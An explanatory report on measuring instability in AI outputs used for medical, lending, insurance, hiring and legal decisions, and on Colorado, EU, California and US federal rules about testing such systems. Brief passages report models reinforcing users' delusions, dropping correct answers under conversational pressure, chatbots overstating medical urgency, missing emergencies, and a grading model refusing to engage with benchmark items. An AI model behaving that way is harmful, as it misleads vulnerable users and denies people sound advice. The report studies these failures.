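# Behavioural Testing of AI in Medicine, Credit, Insurance, Hiring, Law and Customer Communication

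## Why an unstable AI answer can do harm, and how instability is measured

Behavioural testing means judging a system by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside it. To test a large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, a tester submits questions or case files, records the answers and compares them with each other or with a known standard. Most hospitals, lenders, insurers, employers and law firms use models through a supplier's service and cannot inspect them, so they can usually run only behavioural tests.

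Much AI text hardly needs testing. A clumsy sentence in a draft email wastes a minute of somebody's time. An output has consequences when it is used in a decision about a person, as when a model's score helps determine whether a patient gets a bed or a borrower gets a loan. Lawmakers call a decision consequential when it materially affects someone's access to care, credit, insurance, work or housing. An output can also serve as something the law requires, such as the reasons a lender must give for a refusal or the brief a lawyer files in court. And when a chatbot answers a customer's question about the refund policy, it does so on behalf of the organisation, which may have to honour the answer.

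Behavioural instability is a change in the substance of an output when nothing that should matter has changed. In all these settings, it makes a right answer less useful because the answer depends on luck. Two borrowers with identical finances may get different decisions because one wrote "I lost my job in March" and the other wrote "my employment ended in March". Instability also makes test results less reliable as evidence. The developer makes the model or the product built on it, and the deployer uses the product on its own patients or customers. However thorough the developer's tests are, the deployer can rely on them only if the system still behaves as it did during testing.

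### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens, where T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and a low temperature makes it more likely to draw the highest-scoring tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a single draw can lead to larger differences. In a customer-support system that can look up accounts and issue refunds, one run may ask a clarifying question, another may check the account first, and another may recommend passing the case to a human, all for the same message. Run-to-run variation is the term for different outputs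 from the same system on the same input.

At a temperature of zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the same input should give the same output. On commercial services it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes this to rounding and changes in batch size. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, changes that order. This alters the last digits of the scores, which can change the top-scoring token when two are nearly tied. The company's engineers asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, using the same request each time, and got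 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts matched, but in a separate speed trial a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

The eighty texts do not give eighty different answers, since Queens is in New York City, but answers can vary too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier findings that both the text and the final answer that software extracts from it varied at temperature zero. Variation can also occur without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, and outputs still diverged when the server reused stored computation from earlier requests. With that reuse switched off, the runs repeated token for token.

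So setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but few other sources of instability. Some services do not offer the setting in every mode. Even a perfectly repeatable system can give one answer to a question and a different answer to its paraphrase, and repeat both answers every time.

Irrelevant details are one source of instability. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) describes 44,000 simulations in which models scored psychiatric patients' risk of hospitalisation, with clinically insignificant features added to the cases. The scores shifted by a statistically significant amount in nearly all settings. A few such features were enough, and adding more made little difference, which is a concern because real medical records contain many of them. With so many simulations, however, even small shifts can be statistically significant, and significance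 does not show how many patients would have crossed a threshold for admission. In law, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the order of parties and arguments, which should be irrelevant, exposed instability in every model tested on hard legal questions.

When a system retrieves past cases to help decide a new one, those cases can change its decision. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), seven models decided requests under written rules, so the outcomes recorded in past cases should have carried little weight. Those outcomes pulled DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's decisions by 39.1 points, but the largest Claude and GPT models showed no such pull. However, when the outcomes were removed, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing approvable past cases than after seeing deniable ones.

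Models can also become less reliable over a long conversation. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed 17 models the options for multiple-choice questions from three clinical benchmarks one turn at a time, as a patient might keep raising new possibilities. Once a model had chosen the right answer, each later turn offered a wrong alternative, and the model could stay or switch. In another version, the researchers removed the right answer, so the correct response was "none of the above". On the MedQA benchmark, compared with showing all the options at once, accuracy fell by an average of 16.4 points and correct abstention by 32.4. On another benchmark, a set of real cases published in JAMA journals, GPT-5.2, one of the study's two commercial models, lost only 2.3 points when it had a right answer to keep but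 29.5 when it had to keep abstaining. This difference matters in medicine, where "I can't tell from this" is often the safe reply. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that systems that look up documents became less accurate and less reliable across turns, but that at least one model kept nearly all its single-turn performance.

Finally, the supplier may change the system. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine model providers on what they disclose about changes after release. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but many customers use an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. Only two of the nine publish a central list of which version each alias currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the published safety evaluation. Even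 a fixed version number may not keep the system's behaviour the same, because a provider can also change the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the routing of requests around an unchanged model.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, show how much an AI's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. They simulated conversations with users who held delusions or believed conspiracy theories, and compared their October 2025 results for a ChatGPT-5 alias with results another project had obtained in August on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, outweighed helpful ones roughly tenfold. By October, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a similar margin. Although this was an improvement, it would have invalidated any test a deployer had run in August. The team also found that ChatGPT-4o's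 harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the programming interface, which testers normally use, as in the chat window, so a test of one is poor evidence about the other.

### Measures, and a loan file

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes between two conditions that should give the same result. *RADE* (2026) applies this measure to updates as D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)], where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answer, abstain or escalate. A value above zero is not necessarily a failure, because the new version may have corrected an old mistake, so the tester needs to inspect the requests whose outcome changed. The formula does not count changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same.

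A flip rate treats each answer as the only one the system could give. To see the spread of possible answers, a tester has to repeat the run. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) do this for several tasks, including borrower classification. They fix the prompt and settings, run the task N times in fresh sessions, and group answers that mean the same thing. The share of runs that give each answer, nᵢ/N, forms the empirical distribution. One of their measures for comparing two such distributions, p and q, is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

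Suppose a lender's model reads one loan file 100 times and recommends approval 80 times, referral to a human 15 times and refusal 5 times. Someone then rewords the file without changing any facts, and the model reads it another 100 times.

| Answer | Original file | Reworded file | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Refer | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Decline | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

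The differences add up to 0.30, and half of that is 0.15, which means 15 of every 100 answers would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Some of this could be chance. Two batches of 100 runs on the same file would typically be about 0.06 apart. If the rewording had no effect, a standard chi-squared test gives a probability of roughly 3% for a gap at least this large. That is decent evidence of an effect, though a careful lender would do more runs.

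Other ways of summarising the same 200 runs give quite different results. The most common answer is "approve" both times, so a test that compares only the most common answers records no flip. A test that runs each version once has a 44% chance of recording one. But two runs on the original file would disagree 33.5% of the time, so most of that 44% is run-to-run variation, not an effect of the rewording. A flip rate means little without this baseline, which published studies do not always report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou as an exception. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and also reported how often one version disagreed with itself, which was 2.8% and 7.0%.

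The distance also does not reflect severity, since a move from approval to referral counts as much as a move from approval to refusal. Refusals tripled in this example. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest assigning a cost to each answer and averaging the costs. If this borrower deserves the loan, and the lender counts a referral as 1 and a refusal as 5, the expected cost rises from 0.40 to 0.95.

What if the tester sees no failures at all? If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 300 independent runs is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 1%, or 100 people in every 10,000. The word "independent" carries weight here: a customer of a closed commercial model cannot verify that its runs are independent.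 And 300 clean runs on one file say nothing about the next file. (For agents, systems that act over many steps, testers also count how often every one of several attempts succeeds.)

### What average accuracy hides

A paraphrase test rewords a question and checks whether the answer stays the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 13 models and four public question sets, two factual (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematical (GSM8K and MATH-500). A language model wrote the paraphrases. The team discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then those that failed either of two automatic checks for identical meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions had exactly the same meaning in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the set. The researchers switched off random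 sampling.

Rewording the questions had little effect on average accuracy, which typically moved by 0 to 5 points and never by more than 7.3, but it changed many individual results. The researchers compared each model's result on the original wording with its majority result across all wordings, and called the share of questions where the two differ the mismatch rate. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA by either count, but its mismatch rate was 23.12%. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA shifted by a tenth of a point, while 13.94% of its results changed. In the worst case, a single model gave conflicting results on 47.55% of the paraphrase sets.

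A model's accuracy can stay the same while its individual decisions change. Suppose a model handles 100 applications and gets 80 right. After a rewording, 10 of the right decisions become wrong and 10 of the wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 80%, but 20 applicants have had their decisions changed. Average accuracy is a reasonable guide for choosing between models, but it doesn't show the harm to the ten people who should have been approved and now are not.

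Some of the mismatch is of a different kind. On the factual sets, graders labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen-3 0.6B got practically no SimpleQA question right in any wording but still had a mismatch rate of 9.13%, so its answers must have changed between wrong guesses and declining to answer. The models are also old by now, with GPT-4.1 the strongest of the GPT entries. Within the Qwen family, larger versions were steadier, and so were versions that wrote out their reasoning first, though neither became fully stable. The task also matters a good deal, as GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results on 29.71% of the SimpleQA sets but only 7.69% of the MATH-500 sets.

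*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from paraphrases to conversations. Its software keeps each question from an existing single-question benchmark word for word and surrounds it with material that should not change the answer. Sometimes this is an earlier exchange that conveys the user's first language, education, insurance status or manner of speaking. Other times it is a wrong answer suggested by the user, a false statement, a loosely related fact, or just "Are you sure?" The paper reports a flip rate, which counts changes between correct and incorrect in both directions, and a degradation rate, the share of originally correct answers that become incorrect. On HealthBench, a set of medical queries, the loosely related facts produced the highest degradation rate, 27.2%. The user details produced rates above 17% in some cases. The models came from the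 GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 families.

These rates include ordinary run-to-run variation. On HealthBench, another model grades the answers, and a change of more than 0.3 in the grade counts as a flip. An automatic judge accepted all of the altered HealthBench questions as the same task as the originals. It accepted only 35% on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, partly because it refused to engage with the questions, so the StrongReject results are weak.

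### Evidence of stability

Some researchers think concern about AI's sensitivity to wording is overstated. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong because it uses a synonym. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found that five leading models' yes-or-no moral verdicts varied on between 0 and 7 of 100 scenarios across three repeat runs. The models also gave the same verdict on at least 9 of 10 paraphrase pairs, but ten pairs is a tiny sample, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a larger sample of 262 matched prompts about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain, and found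 no statistically reliable shift under paraphrase in four recent models. But that result concerns how often the models chose one side overall, which can hide offsetting changes just as average accuracy can.

However, *Brittlebench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as openly available models when testers altered words or added context, while padding the prompt had little effect. The scoring objection is strong against older studies but weaker against Faghih and colleagues, who graded free-form answers for correctness and treated equivalent numbers as equal. Stability seems to depend on both the model and the task, so a lender has to test a model on loan files and can't infer its stability from tests on moral dilemmas.

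### What "required" can mean

Such tests may be required in very different senses. A statute may order a test outright, so that omitting it is a breach even if nobody is harmed. A regulator may make approval conditional on validation, meaning evidence gathered before use that a system is fit for a stated purpose; without it, a developer cannot lawfully sell the product for that purpose. A supervisor, such as a banking regulator, may expect testing that no statute spells out, and will raise its absence at the next examination. Or no authority may ask for anything in advance, and the deployer needs the tests only when someone sues and it has to show a court that it took reasonable care.

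According to Garcia-Lorite and Merino, SR 26-2, the 2026 US guidance on how banks should manage model risk, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and fast-changing, so a bank cannot determine its duties for a chatbot from that document alone. The risk framework from the US standards agency NIST is voluntary, though a deployer might well cite it in court as a sign of care. Even a rule that clearly applies may not specify when a test is out of date. Abraham and Bucknall note that governance frameworks often refer to a "material" or "substantial" change to a system without clearly defining when such a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation. A deployer whose supplier has moved an alias to a newer model may therefore have no clear rule on whether last year's tests still count.

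## General laws on automated decisions: Colorado, the European Union, California and US federal agencies

Most rules on AI testing apply to a single industry, but a few laws cover automated decisions across several fields, including lending, housing and hiring. These laws differ mainly in whether they require someone to check the system before using it or only to inform people about it. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that required checks, but it replaced that law with one that only requires informing people before any company had to comply with the original.

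### Colorado's first law and its repeal

Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It covered "high-risk" systems, which help make consequential decisions. Developers and deployers of these systems would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which roughly means unlawful disadvantage to a group such as a race or sex. Deployers would also have needed a risk management programme, a yearly impact assessment of each system and a yearly review for discrimination. The impact assessment would have had to include the system's known limitations and any metrics used to evaluate its performance. A company that followed the prescribed steps would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, but the attorney general could have rebutted that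 presumption with evidence.

This duty of care covered discrimination but not instability, so a lender whose model refused one in twenty good borrowers at random, whatever their race or sex, would probably not have breached it. Accurate performance metrics might still have exposed the problem.

StateScoop reported that companies objected to the cost and likely effect on innovation. Governor Jared Polis supported a delay, and in August 2025 legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Act. It made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It argued that developing a model is an expressive act and that Colorado would force it to change its training data and system prompts (a model's standing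 instructions) to suit the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April (Proskauer, *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026). This was the federal government's first move to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, less than two weeks before their session closed, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The rewrite was already well under way when the lawsuit was filed, though the lawsuit may have hurried legislators. Polis's working group had delivered its draft in March, and Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026) reports testimony that the work had taken six months and hundreds of hours.

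### What replaced it

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the earlier law's duty of reasonable care, risk management programmes and impact assessments (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, 2026).

Suppose a landlord uses a tool that scores applicants from 0 to 100, and refuses someone who scored 41. The landlord must give notice before using the tool, but a prominent posting or link is enough. Within 30 days of the refusal, the landlord must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant must also have a simple way to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. The applicant can then ask to correct factual errors in that data. The applicant can also ask for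 a person to reconsider the decision, but the landlord has to provide this only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The landlord must keep, for at least three years, records that show compliance.

The right to correction does not cover scores or predictions. If a mistaken eviction record caused the score of 41, the applicant can have the record corrected. But if the cause was chance variation between runs or an odd phrase in the application, there is no factual error to correct, and the applicant has to rely on human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the tool's output. This standard is hard to meet because people readily accept a machine's suggestions.

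The Act does more about silent updates and, unlike many governance frameworks, defines a "material" update as any that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use. The developer must notify deployers of these updates within a reasonable time and keep version identifiers and changelogs for three years. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or sold the system for consequential decisions, so a landlord who builds a scoring tool on a general-purpose chatbot service may get no notice. Deployers that are notified have no duty to test the system again.

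The Act does not require testing. Developers must disclose "known limitations", but a developer that has never tested its product knows of few. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, asked the public whether developers should have to disclose any testing, with its methods and results, and whether they should have to say so if they did none. The accompanying draft, the department's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), included neither requirement, but it did call for developers to include methods for monitoring the system in their instructions.

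Another part of the August draft might have made testing hard to avoid. A refusal notice would have to give specific principal reasons, such as "credit score and length of employment" rather than "internal policies". A deployer that could not explain those reasons accurately would be in breach. Suppose the landlord's tool attributes the 41 to a short rental history on one run and to low income on the next. To find out which is accurate, the landlord would have to do what amounts to a behavioural test, though it isn't called that in any rule, by repeating the run and changing one fact at a time.

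Much of medicine and insurance falls outside the Act. Hospitals and other organisations under federal health-privacy law are largely exempt except as employers, though they must give patients a general notice that they use such technology. Medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees are also exempt. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. A lender can combine the state notice with its federal adverse action notice.

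Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company will usually get 60 days to correct a fixable violation before the attorney general acts, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the Act in 2026–27, enough for an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. Colorado's older anti-discrimination statutes may give companies a stronger reason to test, because people can still sue under them. The Act provides for dividing the fault between developer and deployer, and voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. A deployer therefore can't rely on a developer's promise to cover the damages, and test results would help it to defend itself.

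### When a score "materially influences" a decision

All of this applies only if the tool "materially influences" the decision. Under the Act, the output must be more than a de minimis (negligible) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or recommending a result. Software used solely to summarise, translate or organise information for human review is exempt.

The law is hardest to apply when a person makes the final decision, as when a loan officer sees a low score, reads the bank statements and refuses the loan. The Department of Law proposed two standards for deciding whether the score influenced such a decision. Under the first, the score's effect would be negligible only if it was trifling or incidental. Under the second, the effect could be negligible if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role, so a score could have some real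 effect on the decision and still fall outside the law.

Under both versions, if the output was about the applicant, the officer reviewed it and the decision agreed with it, the law would presume that the output influenced the decision unless the deployer showed otherwise. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) reports that the October revision adopted the second standard and kept the presumption. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It would apply even when a trained officer reached the same conclusion independently, so deployers with accurate tools and competent staff would have to rebut it most often.

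The objection has force, but deployers have a practical way to get evidence. Officers could record their own judgment on each file before they see the score. The first standard explicitly listed this as grounds for rebuttal. If seeing the score rarely changes their decisions, the deployer has a decent case that the score's influence is negligible, whereas many changes would show that the presumption was right.

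### The state of the rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general has to adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes and more time at the public hearing on 26 October. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. In a letter accompanying the October draft, the attorney general had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw notes that such a statement isn't binding. The Act doesn't make its start date depend on the rules being finished, though Davis Polk suggests that it will start on time only if they are.

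The lawsuit makes the start less certain. On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case, and with it enforcement of the 2024 Act, at the joint request of xAI and the state. It gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. The wording is ambiguous. In the reading given in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the passage of a new law would start the 28 days, which would then have ended in June. In the law firm Baker McKenzie's reading, final rules under either law would start them, so rules adopted in late December would give xAI until late January.

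The second reading fits better with later events. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), a trade-press article, reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. According to Baker McKenzie, the court's order also bars investigations into violations of the 2024 Act up to 14 days after its ruling on the injunction. If that protection carries over to the new Act, companies could face no risk of enforcement for the first weeks or months of 2027. It isn't clear that it does, because the legislature has since rewritten the law that xAI challenged. xAI would also need new arguments, because its main target, the duty to prevent discrimination, is gone. Compulsory disclosures can still raise free-speech questions, though.

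### The EU's testing duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly requires testing of high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding eligibility for public benefits and helping judges to apply the law. AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, is also high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product before sale. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision (nearly the same criterion as Colorado's). This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so most tools that score applicants or borrowers remain high-risk.

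Article 9 requires the provider, the Act's term for the developer, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance, to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with it.

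"Consistently" comes close to a ban on unstable behaviour, but the Act sets no numerical limit. A provider of a credit-scoring model could allow up to 2% of decisions to change when files are reworded, test 1,000 reworded files and pass with 15 changed decisions. Another provider could allow 10%, or measure only average accuracy. A regulator could argue that either choice was inappropriate for lending, but it would have no statutory figure to cite. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside examiner. The deployer has lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions, assign competent human oversight and monitor the system in use.

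None of these duties applies yet. The standards were late, and the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the rules for the Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. A lender in the EU that uses an unstable scoring model in 2026 therefore does not breach Article 15, though other laws on credit, data protection and discrimination still apply.

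### California: assessments, notices and a way out

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, issued under the state's privacy law, also become binding on 1 January 2027. They cover fewer organisations than Colorado's law, which sets no minimum size and includes nonprofits. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules apply only to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

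California also sets a higher threshold for the technology itself, covering a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can stay outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The lender whose loan officer reads the bank statements would probably fall outside California's rules but might well still fall under Colorado's. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) cites this difference in asking Colorado for a higher threshold.

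Where the California rules apply, a business must give notice before or when it collects the data, which is earlier than Colorado's detailed disclosure. It must also let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal it to a person who can overturn it. On request, it must explain how the system processed a person's information and what the output was.

A business must also complete a risk assessment before using the technology for a significant decision, and must update it after a material change. For uses that began before 2026, the deadline is the end of 2027. The assessment weighs risks to people's privacy against the benefits of the processing. It must describe the system's logic and limitations, but a business could write a plausible description without ever running a test such as submitting the same application twice.

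One of California's exceptions comes closer to requiring a test. A business need not offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool in hiring or admissions decisions solely to assess applicants' ability to perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that relies on this exception needs some evidence that its tool works, most obviously a test. An employer that offers an appeal does not have to meet this condition.

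### Federal agencies

An executive memorandum, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to test the "high-impact" AI they use. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend and operate, issued the memorandum in April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment. Afterwards it has to monitor the system, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal.

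If an agency can't inspect a system, the memorandum also requires it to use other methods, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the supplier test data and obtaining the results. This makes behavioural testing an explicit government requirement, and it undercuts the common excuse that the buyer of a closed model can't test it.

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to comply, and were then to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements. But each agency decides which of its systems count as high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement. Evidence of compliance comes largely from the agencies' own reports, including their yearly inventories of AI uses. An inventory can record that a test took place without showing whether the system gave the same answer twice, so even a complete inventory would be weak evidence of adequate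 testing. The memorandum also does not give someone who was refused a benefit the right to sue over a missing test.

### Testing duties against notice duties

One reason to require testing is that notices and appeals can come too late to help the applicant. Someone who receives a notice of refusal has already lost the flat or the loan, and even a successful appeal may come after another tenant has moved in. Another reason is that a single applicant sees only one answer, and can't tell whether the same file would have passed on another run.

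Reviewing only the refusals that applicants contest can miss most of a model's errors. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications a year and its model wrongly refuses 200 people, or 2%. If one in twenty of them asks for a review, the reviewer sees ten cases and may correct them all but treat them as isolated mistakes. If the lender had tested the model before launch on a random sample of 300 applications with known right answers, it would have expected to find about six wrongful refusals, and the chance of finding none would have been about 0.2%.

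Critics of the 2024 Act can fairly reply that "reasonable care" does not tell a company how many files to test, what error rate is acceptable or when a new model version makes the old results invalid. A landlord with forty flats cannot hire people to work that out, as a large bank can. A vague duty can also produce a lot of paperwork and very little testing, since the safest course for a lawyer is to document a process. Notices also let applicants find errors that tests can't. An applicant will immediately spot somebody else's eviction in their own record, but no sample of files will reveal it. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the new law's supporters argue that people turned down by a machine deserve to know the criteria and to have a chance to correct mistakes.

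The replacement bill had support from advocacy groups as well as companies. The ACLU of Colorado and a disability coalition testified for it at the Senate hearing (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). They may have preferred a narrower law in force to a broader one that kept being delayed. By October, however, the privacy group EPIC was warning that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

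The switch to notices did not settle the argument about cost. The Chamber now objects that deployers would have to name every source of personal data, including sources further up the supply chain, and Crenshaw complains that the state has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Without one, nobody can say that Colorado chose the cheaper option. Notices may well be cheaper for a small landlord whose supplier provides them ready-made. But a lender that already has thousands of past files with known outcomes can run 300 of them through a model again at little cost, and this may be easier than tracing where a data broker got its records.

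The strongest objection to testing duties is that they are vague, and legislators could address this by specifying the test. They could require a deployer to run a fixed number of files through the system several times, then reword the files and run them again. The deployer would report how often rewording changed the decision (the flip rate) alongside how often the decision changed between identical runs, and would repeat the test after every material update. None of the four regimes requires this. The EU comes closest because it requires thresholds to be set in advance, but it lets the provider choose them.

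## Health advice to the public: the ChatGPT Health triage test and its critics

A legislator prescribing a test for health chatbots would have to decide what the chatbot reads, how it may answer and who marks the answers. In 2026 researchers argued over these choices in a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. One of the experiments that followed showed that changing the format alone could triple the measured rate of missed emergencies.

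The test concerned triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs, so a seriously ill person waits. Over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than the patient needs. It wastes the patient's time and causes worry, and *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* notes that it also worsens crowding, which harms other patients. A missed emergency is usually the worse mistake, but a test has to count both errors, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score if only missed emergencies counted.

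Chatbots overstate urgency to different degrees. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 112 invented psychiatric cases. The chatbots rated 5.5% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, but 97% of all their errors were towards more urgent care. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more.

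### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. It gives the public health advice, including how soon to see a clinician, and no clinician checks that advice first. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began evaluating the tool. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls this the tool's first independent safety evaluation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in Nature Medicine in February.

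The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians, all co-authors, independently placed each of the 60 cases on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They worked from clinical guidelines and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). They accepted only one level for 30 "clear" cases and either of two neighbouring levels for the other 30, the "edge" cases.

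The researchers then tested each case under 16 conditions by varying four details, each with two settings: the patient's race, the patient's sex, an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, and a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. This produced 960 responses in all. They sent each message once, in a new conversation, and told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information given, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. It was told to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

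In the clear cases, the tool was most accurate in the middle of the scale, where 93.0% of semi-urgent and 76.9% of urgent responses were correct. It over-triaged 83 of 128 non-urgent responses (64.8%), mostly recommending a routine appointment and never the emergency department. It under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

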